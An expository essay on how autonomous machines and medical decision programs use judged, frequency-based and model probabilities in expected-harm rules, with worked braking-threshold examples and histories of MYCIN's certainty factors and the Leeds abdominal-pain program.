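# Judged and objective probability in the decision rules of autonomous machines

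## Decision rules and the kinds of probability they use

A decision rule picks one action from those available. An autonomous machine, such as a driverless car or the collision-avoidance computer in an aircraft, applies its rule without waiting for a person's approval. Many of these rules are versions of "choose the action with the least expected harm". To apply that rule, the machine needs a list of each action's possible outcomes, with one number for how bad each outcome would be and another for how probable it is.

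Philosophers call a rule of this kind a normative decision model. It specifies which action someone ought to choose, given the possible outcomes, their values and their probabilities, whereas a psychologist's model describes how people actually choose.

Finding the probabilities is the hard part of applying a decision rule. Anyone can work them out for a roulette wheel by counting the pockets. But when a medical program faces a particular patient, or a car approaches a particular cyclist, there is no record of earlier runs of the same situation, because it has never happened before. The probability comes instead from an expert's estimate, a designer's assumption or a statistical model fitted to other cases. Philosophers were arguing about what such probabilities mean, and when a person should act on them, long before machines used them, and most of their distinctions also apply to machines.

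### Expected utility and expected harm

Expected utility theory is the orthodox normative decision model. Utility is a number for an outcome: the more reason there is to bring the outcome about, the higher the number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines the expected utility of an action A as a weighted sum, with one term for each possible outcome O:

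EU(A) = Σ P(A leads to O) × U(O)

The agent ought to choose an action for which this sum is highest. Expected harm is the same sum with harms in place of utilities. The agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by the size of its harm, adds the results, and looks for an action with the lowest total. When only harm is at stake, both rules select the same action.

In a case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991, a doctor named Jill has three drugs for John's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, and B and C are equally likely to be the cure, then B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, although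 she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. The simpler rule "do whatever is most likely to turn out best" is wrong because it would lead her to prescribe B or C, either of which has a 50% chance of killing John.

Jill's uncertainty is factual, since she has no doubt about what matters morally but does not know what each drug will do. Even so, "ought" has more than one sense in her case. In the fact-relative sense, she ought to prescribe whichever drug cures. In the belief-relative sense, she ought to do what is best by her own probabilities, and in the evidence-relative sense, what is best by the probabilities that her evidence supports. The last two can differ when someone's confidence does not fit the evidence, and the same is true of a machine. If a car's software assigns a danger a probability of 0.004 when the available data support 0.006, the car may do what it ought to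 do in the belief-relative sense but not in the evidence-relative sense.

Utility need not be proportional to money or to any other physical quantity. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, compares an even chance of $16 or $4 with a sure $9.50. The gamble is worth $10 on average. But if utility is the square root of the amount, the gamble has an expected utility of 3 and the sure sum has slightly more, so the sure sum is the better choice. Whoever sets the scale of harms for a machine makes a similar choice, which affects the machine's behaviour as much as the probabilities do.

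The formula does not include the source of a probability. Under one of the theory's axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls stochasticism, which options are permissible depends only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A probability of 0.3 therefore leads to the same action whether it came from ten million radar tracks or an engineer's hunch.

### Frequency, chance, judgement and model

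The mathematics of probability does not help to choose between sources either. In the axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, probabilities are never negative, the probability that some outcome occurs is 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Fair and loaded dice both satisfy these axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that the axioms fix the values of the certain and the impossible event and leave every other starting value open. Choosing those values requires a view of what a probability is.

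The simplest view identifies probability with an observed frequency, the share of recorded cases of a stated kind in which the event happened. John Venn, who developed the idea in the nineteenth century, held that probability is nothing but that proportion. Anyone can check the count, but counts can mislead. A fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten, and it would be odd to conclude from this that its probability of heads was 0.9. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* groups its author with the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and a sandcastle in Santa Monica. Half of these four objects are under seven feet tall, but nobody would say that the author's probability of being under seven feet tall is one half.

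Objective chance is meant to be a probability that belongs to the world, whatever anyone knows or believes, and the counts are meant to be evidence for it. Physicists give a radium atom a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years, and this seems to be a fact about the atom. Karl Popper explained such probabilities as propensities, which are physical tendencies of a repeatable set-up to produce a certain frequency in the long run. Ronald Giere assigned propensities to single trials. His version is the useful one for a machine that faces one decision, since it would give a particular approach to a particular cyclist a chance of ending badly. But the philosopher Donald Gillies objects that nobody can test a statement about a single-case propensity. One outcome is compatible with any value strictly between 0 and 1.

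A judged probability, also called a subjective probability or credence, measures how strongly a person expects an event, given the information they have. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed the theory of judged probability independently at about the same time, according to the textbook chapter *The subjective theory*. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

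The definition explains why judged probabilities should obey the axioms. Suppose a gambler gives one horse a probability of 0.3, another horse 0.3, and the event that one of the two wins only 0.5. A bookmaker can sell him the two separate tickets for a total of 0.6 and buy the combined ticket from him for 0.5. Whichever horse wins, the payments on the tickets cancel out, and the bookmaker keeps 0.1. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and no one can make one against a person whose probabilities obey the axioms.

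Ramsey also saw the limits of betting as a measuring device, and went on to derive probabilities from preferences in general. Suppose that someone is indifferent between an outcome A for certain and a gamble that yields B if X happens and C if it does not. Then

P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

where u stands for utility. With B worth 100, C worth 0 and A worth 70, the person's probability for X is 0.7. (Ramsey obtains the utilities first, with the help of gambles on some event that the person does not care about and regards as even odds.) Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. On this approach even a machine that never calculates a probability has one implicit in its behaviour, so long as its choices are consistent enough. Critics reply that the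 same choices also admit descriptions without probabilities in them, and ask why anyone should prefer the probabilistic one. In practice an interviewer can use a simpler method, which Baron describes: find the urn for which the expert would as soon bet on drawing a red ball as on the event in question. If that urn holds 70% red balls, the expert's probability is 0.7.

Most of the probabilities in current machines are model probabilities, which a model computes after its makers have fitted it to data. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, discuss an insurer who wants the probability that a customer named Alice will die within the next year. There is no frequency for Alice herself, so the insurer groups her with past customers of similar age, weight and health and uses the group's death rate. Training a model, they argue, amounts to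 finding such groups automatically. A model probability is therefore somewhere between an observed frequency and a judgement. It is calculated from recorded cases, but the makers' choice of features and model type helps determine which cases count as similar. Roth and Tolbert cite findings that neural networks of equal accuracy often disagree about individuals, and take them as strong evidence against the suggestion that powerful enough networks avoid the problem of choosing a group.

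### Why a single decision seldom has a frequency of its own

One obstacle to using frequencies is that the event happens only once. If a coin is tossed once and then melted down, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, even if the coin was fair. Similarly, a particular car meets a particular cyclist at a particular junction once, and they either collide or don't. Richard von Mises, who based his theory of probability on frequencies, accepted this consequence and held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. His position is consistent, but it gives the machine no probability to use in its formula.

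The obvious remedy is to borrow a frequency from similar cases, but the result depends on which cases one chooses. A reference class is the set of cases in which someone counts a frequency, and every event belongs to many such classes. Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only 10 paid. Ten of those present were boy scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he got in without paying is 0.99 if one counts him among the spectators, 0.1 among the scouts and 0.33 among the Canadians. (Taken literally, the figures imply that Alfred paid, because nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers unless he is counted in both groups. The puzzle works if at least eleven people paid.) Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, advised using the narrowest class for which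 there are reliable data. Alfred's narrowest class contains only him, and the next two narrowest give different probabilities. A car's designers face the same choice when they decide whether to group a figure standing at the kerb at dusk with all pedestrians, with pedestrians at dusk, or with pedestrians who have stood still for two seconds.

Narrowing the class also reduces the data, which are already scarce for rare harms, and the harms designers worry about most are usually rare. Frequencies in a set of n cases come in steps of 1/n, so a hundred cases can show a rate of 0 or 1% but nothing in between. Even when the steps are small enough, a hazard can be missed by chance. One that strikes 6 times in 1,000 has about a 30% chance of not appearing in 200 cases.

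Old frequencies also go out of date. Using a past rate to predict the next case assumes that the process that produced the rate still works the same way. The theorems that connect long-run frequencies with chances assume that the trials are independent and all alike. According to the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, nobody can know that this assumption is true, so one can only postulate it. A new road layout or a new population of patients may make it false without any sign of this in the records.

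Finally, the machine's own action alters the outcome. Ramsey noticed that placing a bet can similarly change the world, and with it the probability that the bet was supposed to measure. For example, someone who stakes a fortune on sleeping well tonight may lie awake because of it. In Baron's account of the theory, probabilities attach to states of the world that the chooser does not control, but the probability of a collision depends on whether the car brakes. The rule therefore needs the probability of a collision if the car brakes and the probability if it does not. Records mix these together because they come from drivers, or from earlier versions of the machine, that braked when they detected danger. A dangerous kind of situation can therefore have a low recorded collision rate because the drivers or machines reacted to it. The records also do not show what would have happened in those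 cases without braking.

### How the world can discipline a judged number

Frequencies often can't supply the probabilities a machine needs, so designers have to rely on judgements, which may be arbitrary. Strict followers of de Finetti require only that a person's probabilities obey the axioms and that the person updates them on new evidence in the prescribed way. Someone can meet both requirements and still hold very eccentric opinions, so the theory needs a further constraint that ties judged probabilities to the world.

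David Lewis supplied one in 1980 with what he called the Principal Principle. If a rational person knows the objective chance of an event, that person's judged probability is the same number. In symbols, with P for the judged probability and ch for the chance:

P(A | ch(A) = x) = x

Anyone who knows that a coin has a 3/4 chance of landing heads should expect heads to degree 3/4. Under this principle, judged and objective probability agree wherever the chances are known. Where they are unknown, the principle helps less but still constrains the answer. A designer who thinks it equally likely that the chance of a collision is 0.002 or 0.010 should use the average, 0.006. Baron similarly points out that when a probability is itself uncertain, only its mean enters the expected utility in ordinary cases. A parallel principle applies to experts. A person who treats a doctor or a weather forecaster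 as an authority adopts the expert's probability as their own. A machine that runs on expert estimates is built to do the same, so the quality of its probabilities depends entirely on the quality of the expert.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem, which many people consider fatal only to frequency theories, also arises in some form for the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations. On this view, judged probabilities don't escape it just because a person can take everything they know about a case into account without choosing a class. An example from Ramsey shows how the problem can arise for judged probabilities. He asked what probability a man should ideally give to a yellow toadstool being unwholesome, if the man habitually infers unwholesomeness from yellowness. Ramsey's answer was the proportion of yellow toadstools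 that are in fact unwholesome. But if the toadstool in front of the man is also small and growing under a birch, the proportion for toadstools like that may be quite different, and Ramsey's answer doesn't settle which habit the man should have had.

The same disagreement has come up in medicine. Jonathan Fuller proposes that doctors read probabilities about individual patients as credences, because this avoids some important problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller misidentifies the real issue and so does not solve it. If Hájek is right, Devanesan has a point, because a doctor who calls the probability a credence must still decide which patients to base it on.

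Calibration is a more practical check. A person or a model is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events given 10% happen. Calibration can be tested only over a long series of forecasts, not for a single one. It is also an incomplete test, as Baron shows with weather forecasts. Someone who gives the yearly share of rainy days as the forecast every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. If a forecaster instead gives 10% on every day that turns out wet and 5% on every day that turns out dry, the forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones perfectly but are badly calibrated. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish the days. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the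 outcome happened, 0 if not). A forecast of 0.7 for rain, 0.1 for snow and 0.2 for neither, on a day when it rains, scores 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.14, and lower is better. Baron reports that professional weather forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated, and thinks this is probably because the forecasters get extensive feedback and scores of this kind. There is very little such feedback for estimates of rare accidents.

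Baron then uses the Brier score to defend the idea of a true probability. The best judge is the one who achieves the lowest score using all the available evidence, and the "true" probability of an event, if it is anything other than 0 or 1, is the number that judge would give. For a machine, this is a workable meaning of "the true rate", and it does not require belief in single-case propensities.

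Roth and Tolbert extend the check, with a result that is encouraging for machines that make many predictions. They require a model's average prediction to match the average outcome in many reference classes at once, a property known as multicalibration. If two models pass all the tests so far but still disagree about many people, we can group the cases in which the first model gives a clearly higher number than the second. The actual frequency in that group cannot match both models' average predictions, so at least one model is wrong there, and correcting it lowers its squared error. We can repeat this process, but it must eventually stop because the error cannot fall below zero, and the two models then agree almost everywhere. In their illustration, about 34,000 examples are enough to bring two decent models to within 0.05 of each other for 95% of people.

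They state clearly that this does not solve the problem of the single individual. Machines that guard against rare disasters face a further limit. Agreement to within 0.05 is useful for deciding which patients should get a home visit, but useless when the action depends on the difference between 0.004 and 0.006. By the same formula, guaranteeing agreement to within 0.001 would take billions of examples, even after allowing for the small squared error that goes with rare events. This is a worst-case bound, and real data may require fewer examples, but few operators have records on that scale for any one kind of emergency.

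### When an error changes the action

How accurate a machine's probability needs to be depends on how the machine will use it. When there are two actions to choose from, all that matters is whether the probability is above or below a decision threshold, the value at which the rule switches from one action to the other. Baron derives this threshold from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. The worse a miss is compared with a false alarm, the lower the threshold should be. A rule that chooses among more than two actions can have several thresholds. In Baron's medical illustration, a doctor orders a biopsy when the probability of cancer is above 0.30, and a repeat screening in six months when it is between 0.10 and 0.30.

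Suppose a car can brake or carry on, and braking is certain to prevent a collision. Braking causes 1 unit of harm, from the jolt and the delay, and a collision causes 200. If p is the probability of a collision when the car carries on, then carrying on has an expected harm of 200 × p. The car should brake when this is greater than 1, so when p is above 1/200, or 0.005.

Suppose the software estimates p at 0.004 and the true rate is 0.006. The car computes an expected harm of 0.8 for carrying on and does not brake, because braking has a harm of 1. The real expected harm of carrying on is 1.2, so the error adds 0.2 to the expected harm of each decision. Over 10,000 such decisions, the car would cause about 60 collisions, with a total harm of 12,000, compared with 10,000 from braking every time. If the estimate is instead 0.4 and the true rate is 0.1, the estimate is four times the true rate,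 but the error does no harm because the car would brake at either value.

| Estimate | True rate | What the car does | What it should do | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.006 | carries on | brake | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | brakes | brake | 0 |
| 0.006 | 0.004 | brakes | carry on | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | carries on | brake | 19 |

An error in the estimate matters only when the estimate and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is then 200 times the distance between the true rate and the threshold, however far off the estimate was. Mistakes about borderline cases are easy to make but cause little loss. The large losses occur when the software takes a dangerous situation for a safe one, as in the last row of the table. Needless braking loses at most 1 unit per decision, whereas a failure to brake can lose up to 199.

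The threshold depends on assumptions about costs and about how much braking reduces the probability of a collision. If the designers had set the cost of a collision at 150, the threshold would be about 0.0067, and at a true rate of 0.006 the car should carry on. If braking only halved the probability of a collision, the threshold would double to 0.01, and the car should again carry on. Arguing over whether 0.004 or 0.006 is the better estimate can therefore be pointless if nobody has examined the costs or the effect of braking as carefully.

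Severe harms push thresholds towards zero, where every source of probabilities is least reliable. To show with reasonable confidence (a margin of two standard errors) that a rate of 0.006 is above a threshold of 0.005 takes roughly 24,000 comparable and independent cases, about 140 of them collisions. Experts who answer in whole percentages cannot express this difference, because they have to choose between 0%, at which the car never brakes, and 1%, at which it always does. If the designers can defend only a range that includes the threshold, such as 0.004 to 0.006, the rule gives no single answer, and philosophers disagree about what a machine should do then.

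The Brier score, the usual score for probabilities, can also mislead here. Baron defends it on the assumption that the judge does not know what the estimate will be used for, so the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The car's designers know exactly where it lies. On average, an estimate of 0.4 for a true rate of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the squared error, while an estimate of 0.004 for a true rate of 0.006 adds 0.000004. The harmless error therefore adds 22,500 times as much as the one that causes collisions. A more useful test would count how many of the situations the car rated below 0.005 ended in a collision, and search those situations for any recognisable group in which the share was much higher.

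## Medical rule systems: experts' estimates against patient records

In the 1970s, groups at Stanford and Leeds wrote programs that advised doctors on diagnosis. The Stanford program, MYCIN, used numbers that physicians supplied from judgement. The Leeds program, for patients with sudden abdominal pain, used frequencies from hospital records. Neither program treated patients itself, and doctors could ignore its advice. The Stanford group checked what happened to MYCIN's conclusions when its numbers were made rougher, and the Leeds group checked what happened when doctors' estimates replaced the recorded frequencies.

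### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN dealt with meningitis and blood infections. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules, most of which linked findings to a conclusion, such as the identity of the organism responsible. The physicians who supplied the first rules used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan therefore attached a number, which they called a certainty factor, to each uncertain conclusion. It runs from −1, when the findings rule the conclusion out, to 1, when they prove it. A factor of 0 means the findings have no bearing on it.

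A certainty factor is not a probability. It describes how much a finding should change a person's belief. Shortliffe and Buchanan built it from a measure of belief (MB), for findings that favour a hypothesis h, and a measure of disbelief (MD), for findings against it. If P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the finding e, and P(h | e) is its probability afterwards, then

MB = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

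MD = (P(h) − P(h | e)) / P(h)

The measure of belief is the share of the remaining doubt that the finding removes. If a laboratory result raises the probability of an organism from 0.2 to 0.6, the doubt falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the measure of belief is 0.5.

When two rules support the same conclusion, the second removes its share of whatever doubt the first has left:

MB(both) = MB₁ + MB₂ × (1 − MB₁)

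Suppose the two measures of belief are 0.6 and 0.5. The first leaves a doubt of 0.4 and the second removes half of that, so the combined measure is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference. MYCIN combined the measures of disbelief in the same way, and originally subtracted the combined disbelief from the combined belief to get the certainty factor.

The subtraction meant that a single contrary finding could cancel all the evidence for a conclusion. Eight or nine rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 could bring the measure of belief to about 0.999, but one contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199. This was just under 0.2, the cut-off below which MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown. In about 1977, Bill van Melle, another member of the project, changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two measures, which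 gives about 0.99 in the same case.

MYCIN multiplied certainty factors along a chain of rules. If a rule with a factor of 0.7 depended on a condition with a factor of 0.5, the conclusion got a factor of 0.35. When a rule required several conditions at once, the program used the lowest of their factors.

Some of the factors came from published studies, such as those relating the cause of meningitis to the patient's age. Most were physicians' judgements, which mixed probability with the harm of being wrong. For burned patients, one rule suggested treatment for *Pseudomonas* and left out several other organisms that also infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor reading MYCIN's advice might want severity included in this way, but a designer who used such a factor as the probability in an expected-harm calculation would count the severity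 of the infection twice.

Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, based his factors partly on what he knew about patients and partly on how MYCIN behaved. He adjusted them until he had a scale that gave sensible results with the combining formula and the 0.2 cut-off, then kept that scale fixed, in steps of 0.05. His colleague Bill Clancey objected in an e-mail of February 1976 that nobody had a sure sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1. Jan Aikins, also on the project, passed on a Stanford professor's warning that infectious-disease experts on the East Coast would probably disagree with Stanford's numbers.

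### Why MYCIN's authors did not use Bayes' theorem

Most diagnostic programs of the time combined evidence with Bayes' theorem, and MYCIN's developers first tried to do the same. In the textbook version, given in Bland's *The Bayesian approach to computer-aided diagnosis*, the probability of a diagnosis given a patient's data is proportional to the probability of those data in patients with that diagnosis, multiplied by the probability of the diagnosis itself. With enough records, the probability of the diagnosis is easy to estimate from the proportion of past patients who had the disease. The probability of the data is much harder to estimate, because each patient's data are a combination of findings. Ten yes-or-no findings can occur in 1,024 combinations, and few hospitals have records of enough patients to estimate how often each combination occurs in each disease.

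Researchers got round this by assuming that the findings are independent of one another within each disease, so they needed only ten frequencies per disease, one for each finding. They usually also assumed that every patient had exactly one of the diseases on the list. David Heckerman's encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model* calls this the "idiot-Bayes" model and describes its assumptions as useful but often inaccurate. MYCIN's developers wanted to avoid these assumptions. Data were also scarce. J. Barclay Adams's critique *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, first published in 1976, observes that even with independence a realistic application needed an unmanageable number of probabilities.

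Researchers could ask physicians for the missing probabilities, but physicians were not used to thinking in ratios of probabilities. Adams thought they would be more willing to decide whether a finding tends to prove or disprove a disease, and then rate its weight from 0 to 10. Some of MYCIN's developers also preferred one number per rule to a sounder method that required two or more. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote a memo that set out five alternatives and argued for carefully considering one that included the prior probability of each hypothesis. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was already making good decisions.

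There was also an argument for leaving prior probabilities out. When many organisms could be responsible, each has a small prior probability, and the certainty factor is then close to the probability itself. For example, a factor of 0.7 raises a prior probability of 0.01 to about 0.70. The argument fails for yes-or-no questions, because one of the two answers must have a prior probability of at least 0.5, and the same factor raises 0.5 to 0.85. MYCIN used certainty factors for both kinds of question.

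### What the combining formula assumed

Shortliffe and Buchanan presented their method for MYCIN as an alternative to probability theory. Adams showed that a substantial part of it follows from probability theory if the findings are independent of one another, both among all patients and within each of the groups with and without the disease. This assumption is stronger than the one Shortliffe and Buchanan had hoped to avoid.

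It also restricts which numbers can go together. Suppose that 1 patient in 11 has the disease and that the first finding has a measure of belief of 0.7. The finding raises the probability from 1/11 to 8/11, multiplying it by eight. A second, independent finding multiplies it again. Because no probability can exceed 1, the second multiplier cannot be more than 11/8, so the second measure of belief must be below 0.04. The pair 0.6 and 0.5 is impossible at any prior probability, because Adams's inequality requires two such measures to add up to less than 1. Shortliffe and Buchanan did not mention these limits, and physicians who wrote their rules one at a time had no way of keeping to them.

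Adams also showed that certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose a patient can have two conditions at once, and a finding raises the probability of the first from 0.8 to 0.9 and of the second from 0.2 to 0.8. The certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable condition has the higher factor. That order is reasonable for a measure of how much the finding has added, but wrong for deciding on treatment, which depends on how probable each condition now is.

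In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), Heckerman found a more basic fault, which was that the original definition is inconsistent with the formula for combining factors. He kept the formula and looked for definitions that would fit it. There are infinitely many, and all of them depend on the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The version in his encyclopedia article is

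CF = 1 − 1/λ when λ is at least 1

CF = λ − 1 when λ is below 1

Under this definition, a factor of 0.6 stands for a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 for a ratio of 2. Bayes' theorem multiplies the ratios of independent findings, which gives 5, and a ratio of 5 converts back to a factor of 0.8. MYCIN also arrives at 0.8, but the same factor gives a different probability under each definition. If the disease has a prior probability of 0.1, its odds are 1 to 9. Under this definition, a factor of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 5, making them 5 to 9, a probability of 0.36. Under the original definition, it removes four fifths of the doubt and raises the probability to 0.82. A doctor who starts treatment at 0.5 would therefore treat the patient under the original definition but not under this one. The physician who supplied the 0.6 and the 0.5 may never have thought about which definition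 was meant.

MYCIN's formula agrees with Bayes' theorem only if the findings are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman argues that this condition is essentially impossible to satisfy when there are more than two hypotheses. His example of dependent evidence comes from the Chernobyl disaster. Reports of thousands of deaths on the radio, on television and in a newspaper are strong evidence, unless all three repeat the same source. With a factor of 0.5 for each report, the formula gives 0.875 in either case. The formula also approaches 1 quickly when many weak rules agree, as members of the MYCIN project noticed. Ten rules with factors of only 0.2 give a combined factor of 0.89.

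A chain of rules can even move a belief in the wrong direction. In another of Heckerman's examples, a man hears that his burglar alarm is ringing, and under one of his rules an alarm is evidence of a burglary. The radio then reports an earthquake, which could have set off the alarm instead, so he should now think a burglary less likely. But under his rules, the earthquake is further evidence that the alarm rang, and therefore further evidence of a burglary.

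MYCIN's rules also required physicians to estimate how strongly a symptom points to a disease. Heckerman cites evidence that people are more comfortable estimating how often a disease causes a symptom. That frequency is a fairly stable property of the disease, whereas how strongly the symptom points to the disease also depends on how common the disease and other possible causes of the symptom are. He recommended belief networks, which are diagrams of the direct dependencies between events, with probabilities attached. They let an expert give estimates in either direction. He and Shortliffe later concluded, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, that such networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

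### The test with coarser numbers

MYCIN still gave good advice. Adams accepted this, and thought it was probably because the system's chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Clancey had noticed the same features and suspected that the exact factors made little difference. In 1979 he and Greg Cooper tested this on the ten cases from the project's formal evaluation of the meningitis rules. They rounded every rule's factor to a coarser scale, ran the cases again, and compared the results with MYCIN's usual output.

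| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Size of each step | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

On the coarsest scale, positive factors were rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1. The list of suspected organisms then changed in nine cases, but the therapy changed in only three. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* suggests that the therapy changed less often because one drug works against many organisms, so MYCIN could list different organisms without crossing the decision threshold for a different drug.

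The test was less demanding than it may appear, partly because it used only ten cases. If rounding changed the therapy in a quarter of all cases, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no change in ten. Apart from complete certainty, physicians most often chose factors of 0.8 and 0.2, which rounding to a scale of ten or five intervals leaves unchanged. Rounding also never reverses the order of a stronger and a weaker rule. A physician who consistently overrated one organism could reverse it, but the test did not include such errors. The test also compared the advice with MYCIN's own earlier output, so it measured how stable the advice was, not how often it was correct.

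### The Leeds trials

Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the General Infirmary in Leeds chose to work on acute abdominal pain, a problem for which they could count cases. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a commentary on their work, Hasman writes that it was a good choice because it is common, it has few likely causes, doctors usually diagnose it from symptoms and physical signs, and an operation usually reveals the true cause. The Leeds program used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probabilities of seven conditions, including non-specific abdominal pain, the label for patients in whom doctors found no apparent cause.

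The frequencies still depended on human judgement, since a doctor has to decide whether a patient's abdomen counts as tender. The team checked how far clinicians agreed about each item of information. They dropped the items that clinicians interpreted very differently and wrote precise definitions for the rest.

In 1971 the team ran the program alongside the surgical staff on 304 patients. They entered the findings that the registrar, a doctor of middle rank, had recorded on first seeing the patient, and they kept the program's answer from the clinicians. The program's most probable diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases. The most senior clinician to see each patient was correct in 79.6%, and the registrars in 77.0%. The senior clinicians often saw the patient some hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The team also counted as errors ten cases that the program could not have got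 right, because the patient's condition was not on its list or the clinicians could not agree on the data.

The program distinguished appendicitis from non-specific pain better than the senior clinicians did. Of 85 patients with appendicitis, the program recognised 84 and the clinicians 75. The program also diagnosed appendicitis in 6 patients who had only non-specific pain, and the clinicians did so in 27. Higher overall accuracy would not have been enough to show that the program was better at telling the diseases apart, because surgeons might call doubtful cases appendicitis on the grounds that missing one is more dangerous than operating unnecessarily. That could be the right policy even if it lowered their accuracy. But being readier to diagnose appendicitis reduces missed cases at the expense of more false diagnoses, so it cannot alone explain why the clinicians made more errors of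 both kinds.

Two possible reasons for the program's success remain. It may have had better probabilities than the clinicians, or it may have combined them more consistently. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) describes a trial that can separate these reasons. The program analysed each of 472 patients twice, once using data from 600 earlier patients and once using probabilities that a group of six clinicians had estimated. The arithmetic was the same in both analyses, and only the source of the probabilities changed. Hasman reports that the program performed significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates. The Leeds team concluded that they still needed large surveys of real patients.

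Other researchers had hoped that experts' estimates would make such surveys unnecessary. *Revision of Diagnostic Logic Using a Clinical Database* (Haug, Clayton and colleagues, 1989) still lists the possibility of using such estimates among the attractions of Bayesian diagnosis. The result from Leeds is all the more discouraging because Bayes' theorem requires an estimate of how often a finding occurs in patients with a disease, and Heckerman says physicians prefer to give estimates of this kind.

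Choosing more experienced clinicians might not have helped. *Estimating disease likelihood*, an editorial on a study by Attia and colleagues, reports that when doctors estimated the probability of disease in several written cases, their answers for every case ranged from 10% or lower to 100%. Most estimates were too high, and accuracy was not associated with age, years of practice or specialty. These doctors were estimating how probable a disease was in one patient, as doctors do in practice, but the Leeds clinicians had to estimate something slightly different.

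The trial does not show that recorded frequencies are better for every disease. If the 600 earlier patients had the same mix of conditions as the 304, only about eight had diverticular disease, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall. That is too few for a reliable frequency, and a physician who has seen many more such patients could easily give a better estimate. This would barely affect the overall accuracy, because more than three quarters of the 304 patients had either non-specific pain or appendicitis. A sensible designer might use recorded frequencies for the common conditions and judgement, or a mixture of the two, for the rare ones.

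### Why rough numbers were good enough for MYCIN

The results from Stanford and Leeds are compatible because the two programs used their numbers differently. In MYCIN a single rule often settled a conclusion, and the conditions of that rule were often certain, so an error in one factor was unlikely to grow much. A program that applies Bayes' theorem and treats findings as independent multiplies together a likelihood ratio for each finding, so errors in the same direction compound, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If clinicians overstate each of ten ratios by 20% in favour of the same disease, the odds of that disease come out about six times too high.

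The two programs also had different tasks. MYCIN had to find drugs that would cover a group of likely organisms. Its developers accept that there would have been reason to doubt its ability to pick a single best diagnosis by the highest certainty factor, if it had needed to. The Leeds team scored their program on naming one condition out of seven, where a small change in the probabilities can change the answer. If they had scored it only on whether to operate, some of its mistakes would not have counted, because a patient with a perforated ulcer needs an operation even if the program diagnoses appendicitis.

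The amount of error also differed, because Clancey and Cooper rounded the physicians' numbers, while Leaper and colleagues replaced recorded frequencies with physicians' numbers. Clancey and Cooper did not try recorded frequencies in MYCIN, so their test does not show whether MYCIN would have improved with them, as the Leeds program did.

### Using the frequencies in other hospitals

The 600 earlier patients formed a reference class, and a new patient in another town might not belong to it. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a test of the program in eight centres with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. (This Adams is I. D. Adams, a consultant in Leeds, not the critic of MYCIN.) By then the program compared each patient with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries, so the study did not test whether the original Leeds figures would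 work elsewhere on their own.

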